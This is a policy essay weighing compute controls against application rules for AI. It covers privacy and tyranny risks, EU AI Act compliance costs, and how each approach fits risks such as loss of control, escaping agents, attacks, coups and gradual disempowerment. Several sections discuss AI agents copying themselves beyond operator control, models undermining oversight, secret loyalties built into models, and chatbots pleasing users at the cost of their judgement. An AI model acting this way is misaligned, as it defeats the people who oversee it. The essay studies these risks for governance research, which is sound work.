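Controls on compute and rules on applications both cost money and can cause harm. How much they do of either depends mostly on how strict they are. Reporting a large training run takes a developer some staff time, but enforcing a worldwide limit on training would give the enforcer power over a resource that much of the economy needs.

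### Trade secrets and blocked research

Compute governance usually begins with gathering information, which can leak. Suppose a drug company rents 5,000 chips for three months to train a model on unpublished trial results. Competitors would want to see the regulator's file even if it held only the company's name, the number of chips and the dates.

AI developers have similar secrets. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers increasingly hide how much compute their best models took, because rivals could use the figure to work out what it would cost to catch up. Cloud companies say little about where their largest data centres are or how they run them. If spies stole a government database of this information, the theft could help spread the abilities that the regulator wanted to contain.

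Rules that cover only very large customers reveal almost nothing about individuals, but monitoring ordinary computing would reveal a lot about people's health, politics and private lives.

Limits can also obstruct harmless research, since the size of a training run is weak evidence of its purpose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. Three H100 chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 100 days, for roughly $40,000 at the cloud price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024. Many university research groups could afford that. A run at the treaty's outright limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $4 million, which companies with no interest in building a frontier model could afford.

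### Guardrails for compute control

Sastry and colleagues accept that governments could use compute governance to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. They propose five guardrails, one of which is that governments should control compute only for risks that justify acting in advance.

Compute governance can also leave small-scale computing alone. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The identity checks planned under Executive Order 14110 would have covered only foreign customers renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost $100 million or more.

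Inspectors should also learn only what they need to do their job. In nuclear arms control, "information barriers" let inspectors confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without seeing secret details of its design. An AI chip might similarly report only yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. The drug company could then prove its compliance without describing its project.

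Regulators should review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because controls can become too strict as well as too loose. The law should limit what regulators may demand and from whom. It should also provide for court review, whistleblower protection, independent inspectors inside the agency and public reports.

These guardrails would probably work well for a modest regime, such as one that required reports on the largest training runs, but they suit a strict one much less well. A limit that has to fall as training becomes more efficient will eventually cover the small-scale computing that the guardrails are meant to exclude. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that if governments follow their advice, people will become able to develop some risky abilities on uncontrolled hardware. They want society to use the time before then, and the more powerful controlled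 chips, to build defences.

### Could a strict regime cause its own catastrophe?

Someone who wants to prevent a dangerous ability permanently might reject that compromise and ask for much tighter control. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that such control could be worse than doing nothing. Thedavidsj claims expertise in AI compute and a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls.

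According to thedavidsj, controlling the world's compute to slow AI down could let political leaders make their own rule permanent, and this risk is probably larger than the one the controls are meant to reduce. Whoever controlled the compute would have great power, both because the controls would have to be severe and because the resource is so important. Leaders are more likely to succeed in entrenching themselves at a time when democracy is already weakening. The result might be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering and loss of liberty. People who argue for slowing AI down often compare a large risk of extinction with a delay in benefits that hardly matters on a cosmic scale, without considering the dangers of the method used.

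A government that could switch off any large computing cluster could cripple a company that supported the opposition while using its own AI for surveillance. Dictators have usually depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A ruler with capable AI might need far fewer of them, which is one reason to fear that their regime would last.

The essay also rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. In large quantities, uranium is mainly useful for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that it goes to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so identifying dangerous computing requires looking at what users are doing. The author spent months searching for a technical way to do this without invading everyone's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

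### Replies to the objection

Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model. They still think the nuclear record is encouraging, because the world has produced a lot of nuclear power without any nuclear terrorism. But that record also includes North Korea's development of nuclear weapons. Countries have managed to inspect a dangerous technology worldwide without the inspectors becoming tyrants, but nuclear inspectors have never had the power to switch off large parts of an economy.

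A better reply is that enforcing a high limit doesn't require much knowledge of what users are doing. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s, so inspectors could enforce a limit at that level mainly by watching very large sites, and would have no reason to ask what a hospital did with fifty chips. The privacy objection becomes much stronger as the limit falls. The essay itself accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules, and says the risks grow with the severity of the controls.

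Leaving compute ungoverned could also concentrate power, because a company or government that got far ahead in AI might gain the same kind of dominance without any treaty. The fair measure of a compute regime's danger is therefore how much it would add to the existing risk of permanent tyranny. A regime that kept anyone from getting far ahead might even reduce that risk.

### Weighing one catastrophe against another

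Suppose that *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the regime, and *r* is the fraction of that chance the regime would remove. Let *q* be the chance of permanent tyranny that the regime would add, and *v* how bad tyranny would be compared with extinction, where 1 means equally bad. Ignoring other costs, the regime is worth having if

p × r > q × v

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the regime would halve it but add a 2% chance of a tyranny as bad as extinction. The regime is then worth having, because it removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 2. If the original chance of catastrophe were only 1%, the regime would remove just half a point and do more harm than good. It would also do more harm than good if the original chance were 10% but tyranny were three times as bad as extinction, because a 2% chance of tyranny would then be as bad as a 6% chance of extinction.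 These numbers are all invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence.

The risk also grows the longer a regime lasts. If a regime had a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. This favours a regime that expires unless governments renew it, though such a regime would help only if people used the time to make AI safer.

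The danger also depends on how governments set up the regime. An international body that can only inspect and report is much less dangerous than one government with a remote off-switch for everyone's chips. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses the switch would make abuse harder, but it would also let any one of them block action in an emergency, so this requirement lowers both *q* and *r*.

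Legal safeguards have a similar weakness. Court review restrains only a government that obeys courts, and thedavidsj is most worried about leaders who wouldn't. Dividing physical control of the chips among countries would protect people better in that case, because a leader who ignored the courts at home would still need other governments' help.

### Ball's case against compute control at home

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that compute control is suited to denying adversaries AI capabilities but is a poor fit for domestic regulation.

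Ball expects the controls to weaken over time even abroad. Each one gives the excluded country another reason to build its own chip industry, as China is doing, and the controls lose their force once it succeeds. They also tend to spread. American policy began in 2022 with a "small yard" of restricted products, but closing loopholes led within about two years to the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chips and models worldwide. The regulation of November 2026 again applies to data centres in any country, so Ball's prediction that controls would spread has held up fairly well.

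Ball thinks it would be senseless for a government to deny compute to its own economy. It could instead require chips to check for malicious uses of AI. That would spare developers of open-weight models a monitoring duty they can't perform. But it would also put a deliberate security weakness into every AI chip, and possibly a back door through which the state could monitor all AI computing. Chinese hackers have broken into American telephone networks, at least partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. Users who disliked the monitoring might also move to hardware without it.

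This argument is strong against chips that inspect what their owners are doing, but much weaker against a chip registry or a duty to report large training runs, because neither needs a back door. Denying compute to domestic developers is senseless only if they aren't the danger. Someone who expects an American company to lose control of its model would want the power to stop that company's next training run, even if that did some harm to the economy.

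Ball does see a few domestic uses for such policies, like offering faster building permits to data centres that meet strict security standards. For frontier AI in general, Ball would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies, authorised by the government, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would avoid putting one agency in charge, but a voluntary scheme couldn't stop a developer that stayed out.

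### What application rules cost

Application rules concentrate much less power, but far more companies have to follow them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that documentation and providing information cost about €8,000 for each high-risk system. That figure excludes other duties, such as managing risk and testing for bias.

The quality-management system, a set of procedures for keeping a product up to standard, can cost much more. CEPS, the think tank that helped prepare the Commission's original cost study, estimates in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission left this cost out of its estimate because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality-management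 system.

That may be true of most companies, but the others could face a large expense. If the Dutch maker of the CV-screening tool had an annual revenue of €2 million and no such system, setting one up would take 10% to 17% of a year's revenue, compared with less than 0.02% for a competitor with €2 billion. The 2026 amendment simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes, so the real burden should be lighter than these early estimates suggest.

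Industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that puts annual operating costs at €300,000 and gives figures of more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs. The certification figure also doesn't apply to a CV tool, which doesn't need outside certification.

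CEPS showed that critics who claimed the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025 had applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only an estimated 5% to 15% of systems. Even for those systems, the 17% figure applies only to companies that weren't already meeting any of the law's requirements.

The Commission estimates a maximum total cost of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. It expects a lack of technical standards to raise costs by 34%, based on a survey with 44 responses. The Commission appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57%, which makes the case for postponing the duties look stronger than the Commission claimed.

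Small firms' main problem may be confusion about the rules. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized companies, 30% said they were unsure what the Act covered or which rules applied to them, while only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) were broadly positive about the Act, but those with high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, especially when they used open-source models.

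### Uneven enforcement

The burden also depends on where a company operates. Many EU countries have divided enforcement among several authorities, and some say they lack money and skilled staff. The same CV-screening tool might face a thorough inspection in one country and none in another, which would be unfair to careful companies and to job applicants in the second country.

The Commission calculated that supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models would take at least 117 national officials but only 55 at EU level. This potential saving means that even application rules create some pressure to centralise, though an office that supervises products has far less power than one that controls the world's chips.

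Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's simplification of its digital laws too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

### When compliance looks like safety

A CE mark on the CV tool means its maker has declared that it meets the rules for a recruitment product, but the underlying model might still be able to help someone attack a hospital. A minister who saw thousands of compliant products might conclude that the country had AI risk under control and put off harder decisions about AI development. This danger of false assurance is plausible but not well documented.

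Ball makes the related criticism that extra paperwork can leave unclear what responsible use of AI looks like in a particular field. Rules on use can also direct attention to the wrong place. If criminals used one developer's agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police would have to deal with each fraud, while the developer might have little duty to prevent more of them.

Compute rules can mislead people in the same way. A developer could truthfully say that its model was below the legal threshold, and the public might take this to mean that somebody had found it safe.

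### Who bears the burden?

A proposed US rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required American companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. The Commerce Department expected it to cover at most 15 companies. The proposal was based on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, but the proposal still gives an idea of what reporting would cost.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Estimated cost |
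|---|---|---|
| US proposal on reporting large training runs and clusters | 0 to 15 companies | 5,000 hours of work a year in total |
| EU duties for providers of high-risk systems | Up to 7,425 firms | At most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification |
| EU duty to ensure staff understand AI, before the 2026 amendment | About 222,750 firms | Up to €223 million a year |

Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. Even at €200 an hour, the total would be €1 million a year, or 0.5% of the lowest cost estimate for the European high-risk duties.

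The figure of 7,425 firms is rough. The Commission started with the 222,750 EU companies that have at least ten employees and use AI, then assumed that a third of them also develop it and that a tenth of those have high-risk systems. It left out very small companies and foreign suppliers. The staff-training duty cost only about €1,000 per company, but small costs like this add up across many companies. The Commission proposed replacing that duty with one on itself and national governments to encourage such training.

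However, reporting is the cheapest form of compute governance and does much less than the European duties. The think tank ITIF also warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting could be a heavy burden on open-source projects, which may have no single owner to file the reports. A fixed threshold would cover more companies each year, and a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would affect thousands of organisations.

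A strict limit on training would also harm people who never buy an AI chip. If it delayed a model that could have helped find new medicines, patients would wait longer for them. Those patients would have no licence application to appeal, and might never learn of the delay. A mistake under application rules usually does less harm, because a regulator who wrongly blocks one CV-screening tool leaves employers free to use another.

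## Which risks can each approach plausibly address?

Neither approach is worth using against a risk it can't reduce. Limiting the supply of chips would be a poor way to stop a clinic's chatbot from recommending the wrong dose, and telling job applicants that software screens their CVs does nothing to stop a model from escaping during training. Many other risks are harder to match to one approach or the other.

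### Three tests

One test is whether the dangerous step needs a lot of compute in one place. If it does, officials can find the chips and perhaps withhold them. The answer can differ between training a model and running it, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a few dozen can run a copy.

Another test is whether the harm passes through an application with an identifiable operator, such as a hospital that uses diagnostic software, rather than an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model at home.

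The last test is whether people can correct the harm afterwards. A regulator can tolerate some failures and learn from them when the harm is correctable, but a control against irreversible harm has to work before the harm occurs.

These tests show whether a control has something to act on, but not whether a government would use it. "Compute control" here includes measures stronger than any now in force, such as a limit on training that a government imposes on its own companies.

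### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A limit on training restricts capability, and rules on how organisations use AI restrict opportunity. Neither changes what a model tends to do, which depends on how its developer trains it.

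Training and internal deployment use a great many chips, so governments can act on the risks that arise there by controlling compute. A government could prevent a loss of control by keeping training below the level at which models become dangerous, if it knew that level and were willing to restrain its own companies. A fixed limit would only delay the danger as training methods improved. No government has tried this, so the argument is untested. Application rules don't apply until there is an application, as OpenAI's containment failure in September showed, unless lawmakers extend them to internal use. But the developer is easy to identify, so rules on containment, monitoring and security could cover much of what application rules miss.

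Loss of control could also begin with agents that thousands of organisations already use. A limit on training might delay more capable agents but would do little about existing ones. Application rules are more useful here, because nearly every agent starts with a known operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the danger: the importance of the systems it deals with, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A hospital could let an agent book appointments without connecting it to the drug pumps or allowing it to open cloud accounts. Such precautions have worked well in computer security, but nobody knows how well they would hold against a much more capable model.

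If an agent copied itself to computers outside its operator's control, revoking its permissions would achieve nothing, but compute control might help a little. The report, which covers research up to December 2025, found that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Models have improved since, but strict customer checks would still hinder a runaway agent or a human criminal. Cloud companies can also suspend accounts, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this doesn't affect computers on a customer's own premises.

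### Attacks by small groups

Suppose a group uses a hosted model to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack. Chip controls could have delayed the model, but they can't stop the group from using it, because its requests need very little compute. Rules that depend on an application's declared purpose don't help much either, because the attackers won't declare theirs. However, the company that hosts the model can check its customers, refuse requests and close accounts. A legal duty to do this would fall between the two approaches, since it covers a model in use without being tied to one application. It works only if the company sees enough of the plan to recognise it, and the group may split its requests among several companies.

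There is good evidence that hosting companies can apply these controls, but little evidence of how many serious attacks the controls would prevent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also notes that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder novices. Cyberattacks and biological attacks differ most on the last test, because a company can often restore hacked computers from backups, while nobody can reverse the harm from a pandemic.

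If the same four people download an open-weight model, there is no hosting company to stop them, so application rules have nobody to act on. Compute control can delay the release of such a model, by months if it covers only the leading closed developers and perhaps by years if every developer complies. After release it can do almost nothing. Even the inspection schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten studied deal with specialised AI chips, and their analysis leaves out the consumer graphics chips on which a compressed model might run.

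The best remaining opportunity comes just before release, when a government could require the developer to test for dangerous abilities and keep the weights private if it finds any. After release, society has to rely on measures such as screening DNA orders, patching software and preparing for epidemics.

### Racing between states

A government needs a lot of compute to build frontier AI, and American export controls provide evidence that one country can slow another's progress. But slowing a rival doesn't end a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a country with superintelligent AI could forcibly stop all other AI programmes, through threats or military action. A government that expected this from its rival would have a strong reason to hurry, or even to attack first.

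An agreement limiting compute on both sides would address the race more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it would also need rules and an institution to settle disputes and penalise violations, so governments would still have most of the political work to do even if chip inspections were perfect.

Rules for military uses of AI can target an identifiable operator, the armed forces, but the government that commands them also writes the rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used only for military purposes. A state could still require human approval before its forces attack, or keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Requiring human approval wouldn't help much if the officer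 giving it had stopped questioning the machine's advice.

### Seizure of power

According to Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. An AI workforce might be loyal to one leader and carry out orders that human staff would have refused. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a model that everyone else trusts, or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves.

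The compute and the operator are both easy to identify in this case, but that may not help, because the plotters may own the compute or run the application. Compute controls could reveal that one company or ministry was acquiring far more computing power than anyone else, and could keep it from getting too far ahead. The controls would also give more power to whoever ran them.

Application rules could help if they applied to the state as well as companies. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent suppliers.

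*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into how rulers guard against coups by dividing armed force among several organisations. It argues that dividing control over computing helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. For example, if a defence ministry buys AI from three suppliers that all rent the same company's data centres, that company could switch off all three.

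A company might also gain this kind of power without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes governments coming to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds economic routes, such as a leading company filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation so that its temporary lead becomes permanent. Competition law would probably address these economic routes better than either chip controls or product rules. It is debatable whether any of these measures would stop a determined group with very capable AI, because nobody has yet seen such a group try to gain this kind of power.

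### Ordinary harms

AI systems can make biased hiring decisions or give bad medical advice without frontier-scale training. Rite Aid started using its facial-recognition system in 2012, long before anyone trained models on today's scale, so a compute limit would not have protected the customers it wrongly flagged. Application rules suit such cases much better because the operator is usually known and a regulator can order changes that protect the next customer or patient, though some harms, such as a patient's death, can't be undone.

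The evidence that these rules work is mixed. Safety regulation has a good record in aviation, but New York's hiring law shows how little a rule may achieve if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. The rules also leave a gap for general chatbots, which someone with chest pain may ask for advice even though nobody sold them as medical devices. More reliable models would help that person more than a rule for medical products would.

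None of these harms threatens humanity by itself. Some researchers think that enough of them together could.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

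Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

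One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to the way COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but not that the world would be unable to recover.

The trigger in the story is itself a huge attack, which better security might prevent. Still, the same attack would probably do less harm in a country where people trusted official announcements and engineers could run the grid by hand, so the earlier erosion matters even if it couldn't cause the catastrophe alone.

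For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, including international monitoring of advanced AI development, much as governments try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. Compute control could be part of the central system. Application regulators could be part of the network, but only if someone combined their information.

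### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or any AI system plotting against it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. AI could remove that need.

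In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their work, and people spend the money on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, much less of the money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want.

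States also depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect tax revenue from AI to have a similar effect. A ruler with automated police would also worry less about officers refusing orders.

A healthy state could try to correct an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The remedy would protect people's income only for as long as the government wanted to, and it would weaken one of the ways people can pressure the government to keep doing so.

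Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and armed forces may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to hand over more work can make sense for whoever makes it. People might remain rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

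*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A country that lets AI draft its budget for five years and then votes to stop has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The result of the last test therefore depends on when it is applied, since people could reverse the process at first but perhaps not later.

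### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Their scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the slide. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Jedlička expects major social conflict, some of it before the technology arrives, because people act on their expectations as well as on past events. The future could then branch or reverse instead of following one trend.

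I think this is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because opposition can fail and conflict can itself do serious damage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that resistance might fail because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and because a government with advanced surveillance could stop protests before they grow.

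There is evidence for parts of the argument but not for the whole. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got more approval than average.

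That finding supports one step in the argument, since a company that trains its chatbot to please users may weaken their judgement without meaning to. But the study mostly examined potential harm to individuals, not whether humanity was losing power. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it isn't an independent test of the theory.

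Evidence about AI's effect on jobs is also preliminary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### Effects that appear only in aggregate

If a catastrophe could build up in this way, application rules would be relevant to existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Several proposals from Kulveit and colleagues are application rules, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular fields.

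The trouble is that most application rules examine one system at a time. Suppose a job applicant applies to twenty retailers, each of which rejects 80% of applicants. If the retailers decide independently, the chance that all twenty reject the applicant is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

If the retailers all use the same CV-screening tool with the same settings, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is 80%, because anyone rejected by one is rejected by the rest. An inspector who visited any one retailer would find the same rejection rate whether or not the retailers shared a tool. Only someone who looked at all the retailers together would notice that a large group of people could no longer get an interview with any of them.

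Gradual change can also pass unnoticed. Suppose a government department hands 5% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year, and an auditor approves each step because it is a small change from the year before. After twenty years, people would make only about 36% of the decisions they made at the start.

In an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, critics who see AI as part of sociotechnical systems would leave systemic risks to someone other than the companies that use AI. This is reasonable for a retailer, which can't study the whole labour market, but a public body then has to do so.

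Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such a body might measure, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Application regulators could supply some of this information. The measurements would be useful only if governments were ready to act on them, for example by limiting automation across a whole sector even when every product in it had passed inspection.

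Human oversight, already a weak safeguard, may weaken further if the people legally required to check an AI system's work gradually lose the skill to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians, after several months of using AI, became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

Even good rules would face the competitive pressure that drives the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. Countries would also have to coordinate, because any that protected human influence on their own might lose ground to the others.

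Compute control could perhaps slow the replacement of human workers by limiting the supply of chips, since AI that replaced millions of workers would need a great many chips running constantly. Governments could also use the total amount of computing as a rough measure of how much work AI was doing. But the chips would be spread over many useful tasks, so there would be no single dangerous training run to stop. A limit low enough to protect human influence would also hold back medical research and other useful work, and governments might have to maintain it for decades.

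### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how the harm arises into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides these into eight more specific risks. The three tests sort risks by where someone could intervene, so the groupings differ.

The report covers loss of control under one heading, but this section needs two, because limiting an agent's permissions doesn't help during training in the way it helps once the agent is deployed in a hospital. The report also covers biological attacks under one heading, although the available controls depend heavily on whether the attacker uses a hosted or an open-weight model. It discusses open-weight models separately, in a chapter on managing risk.

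The report's eight risks do not include racing between states, the seizure of power or biased hiring. The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered. Bad medical advice falls under reliability, one of the report's two kinds of malfunction.

The report discusses gradual erosion in several parts, including those on jobs and human autonomy. It also mentions "passive" loss of control, in which no system resists people, but they lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Its main discussion of loss of control concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine oversight and leaves out the passive cases.

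In the report, systemic risks result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society, while in the EU's AI Act the term refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Work on "systemic risk" under the Act may therefore cover cyberattacks, which the report lists under malicious use.

In the table below, E marks a rating that rests mainly on evidence and A marks one that rests mainly on argument.

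| Risk | Large, concentrated compute? | Identifiable operator? | Correctable afterwards? | Compute control | Application rules | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in training or internal deployment | Yes | Developer, but no application | Perhaps not | Reveals large sites (E); prevents or delays if limits bind domestic developers (A) | Nothing before there is an application (E) | Rules on containment, monitoring and security |
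| Loss of control through deployed agents | For training, not for each copy | Yes, unless the agent escapes | Perhaps not after an escape | Delays more capable agents (A); lets cloud companies cut off some agents (E) | Reduce the chance by limiting access and permissions (A) | Training that makes models less inclined to escape |
| Attack using a hosted model | For training only | Hosting company, but not the attacker | Often for cyberattacks, not for a pandemic | Delays the model (A) | Little, if they depend on declared uses (A) | Customer checks and monitoring by the hosting company |
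| Attack using an open-weight model | For training only | No | Often for cyberattacks, not for a pandemic | Delays release (A); almost nothing afterwards (E) | Almost nothing (A) | Tests before release, DNA screening, software repair |
| Military or state racing | Yes | Yes, but the state writes its own rules | Not after a major war | Slows a rival (E); limits both sides under a treaty (A) | Restrain a state's own forces if it chooses (A) | An agreement and an institution to enforce it |
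| Seizure of power | Yes | Yes, but the operator may be the plotter | Perhaps not | Reveals or limits a large lead, but empowers whoever runs the controls (A) | Help if they also bind the state (A) | Divided control and competition law |
| Ordinary harms | No | Usually | Usually, but not for every victim | Nothing useful (E) | Reduce harms that somebody notices (E, mixed) | More reliable models and compensation |
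| Gradual erosion of human influence | In total, but widely spread | For each system, not for the combined effect | At first, perhaps not later | Slows it at a high cost (A) | Slow it if they cover whole sectors and many countries (A) | Monitoring of combined effects and stronger democratic institutions |
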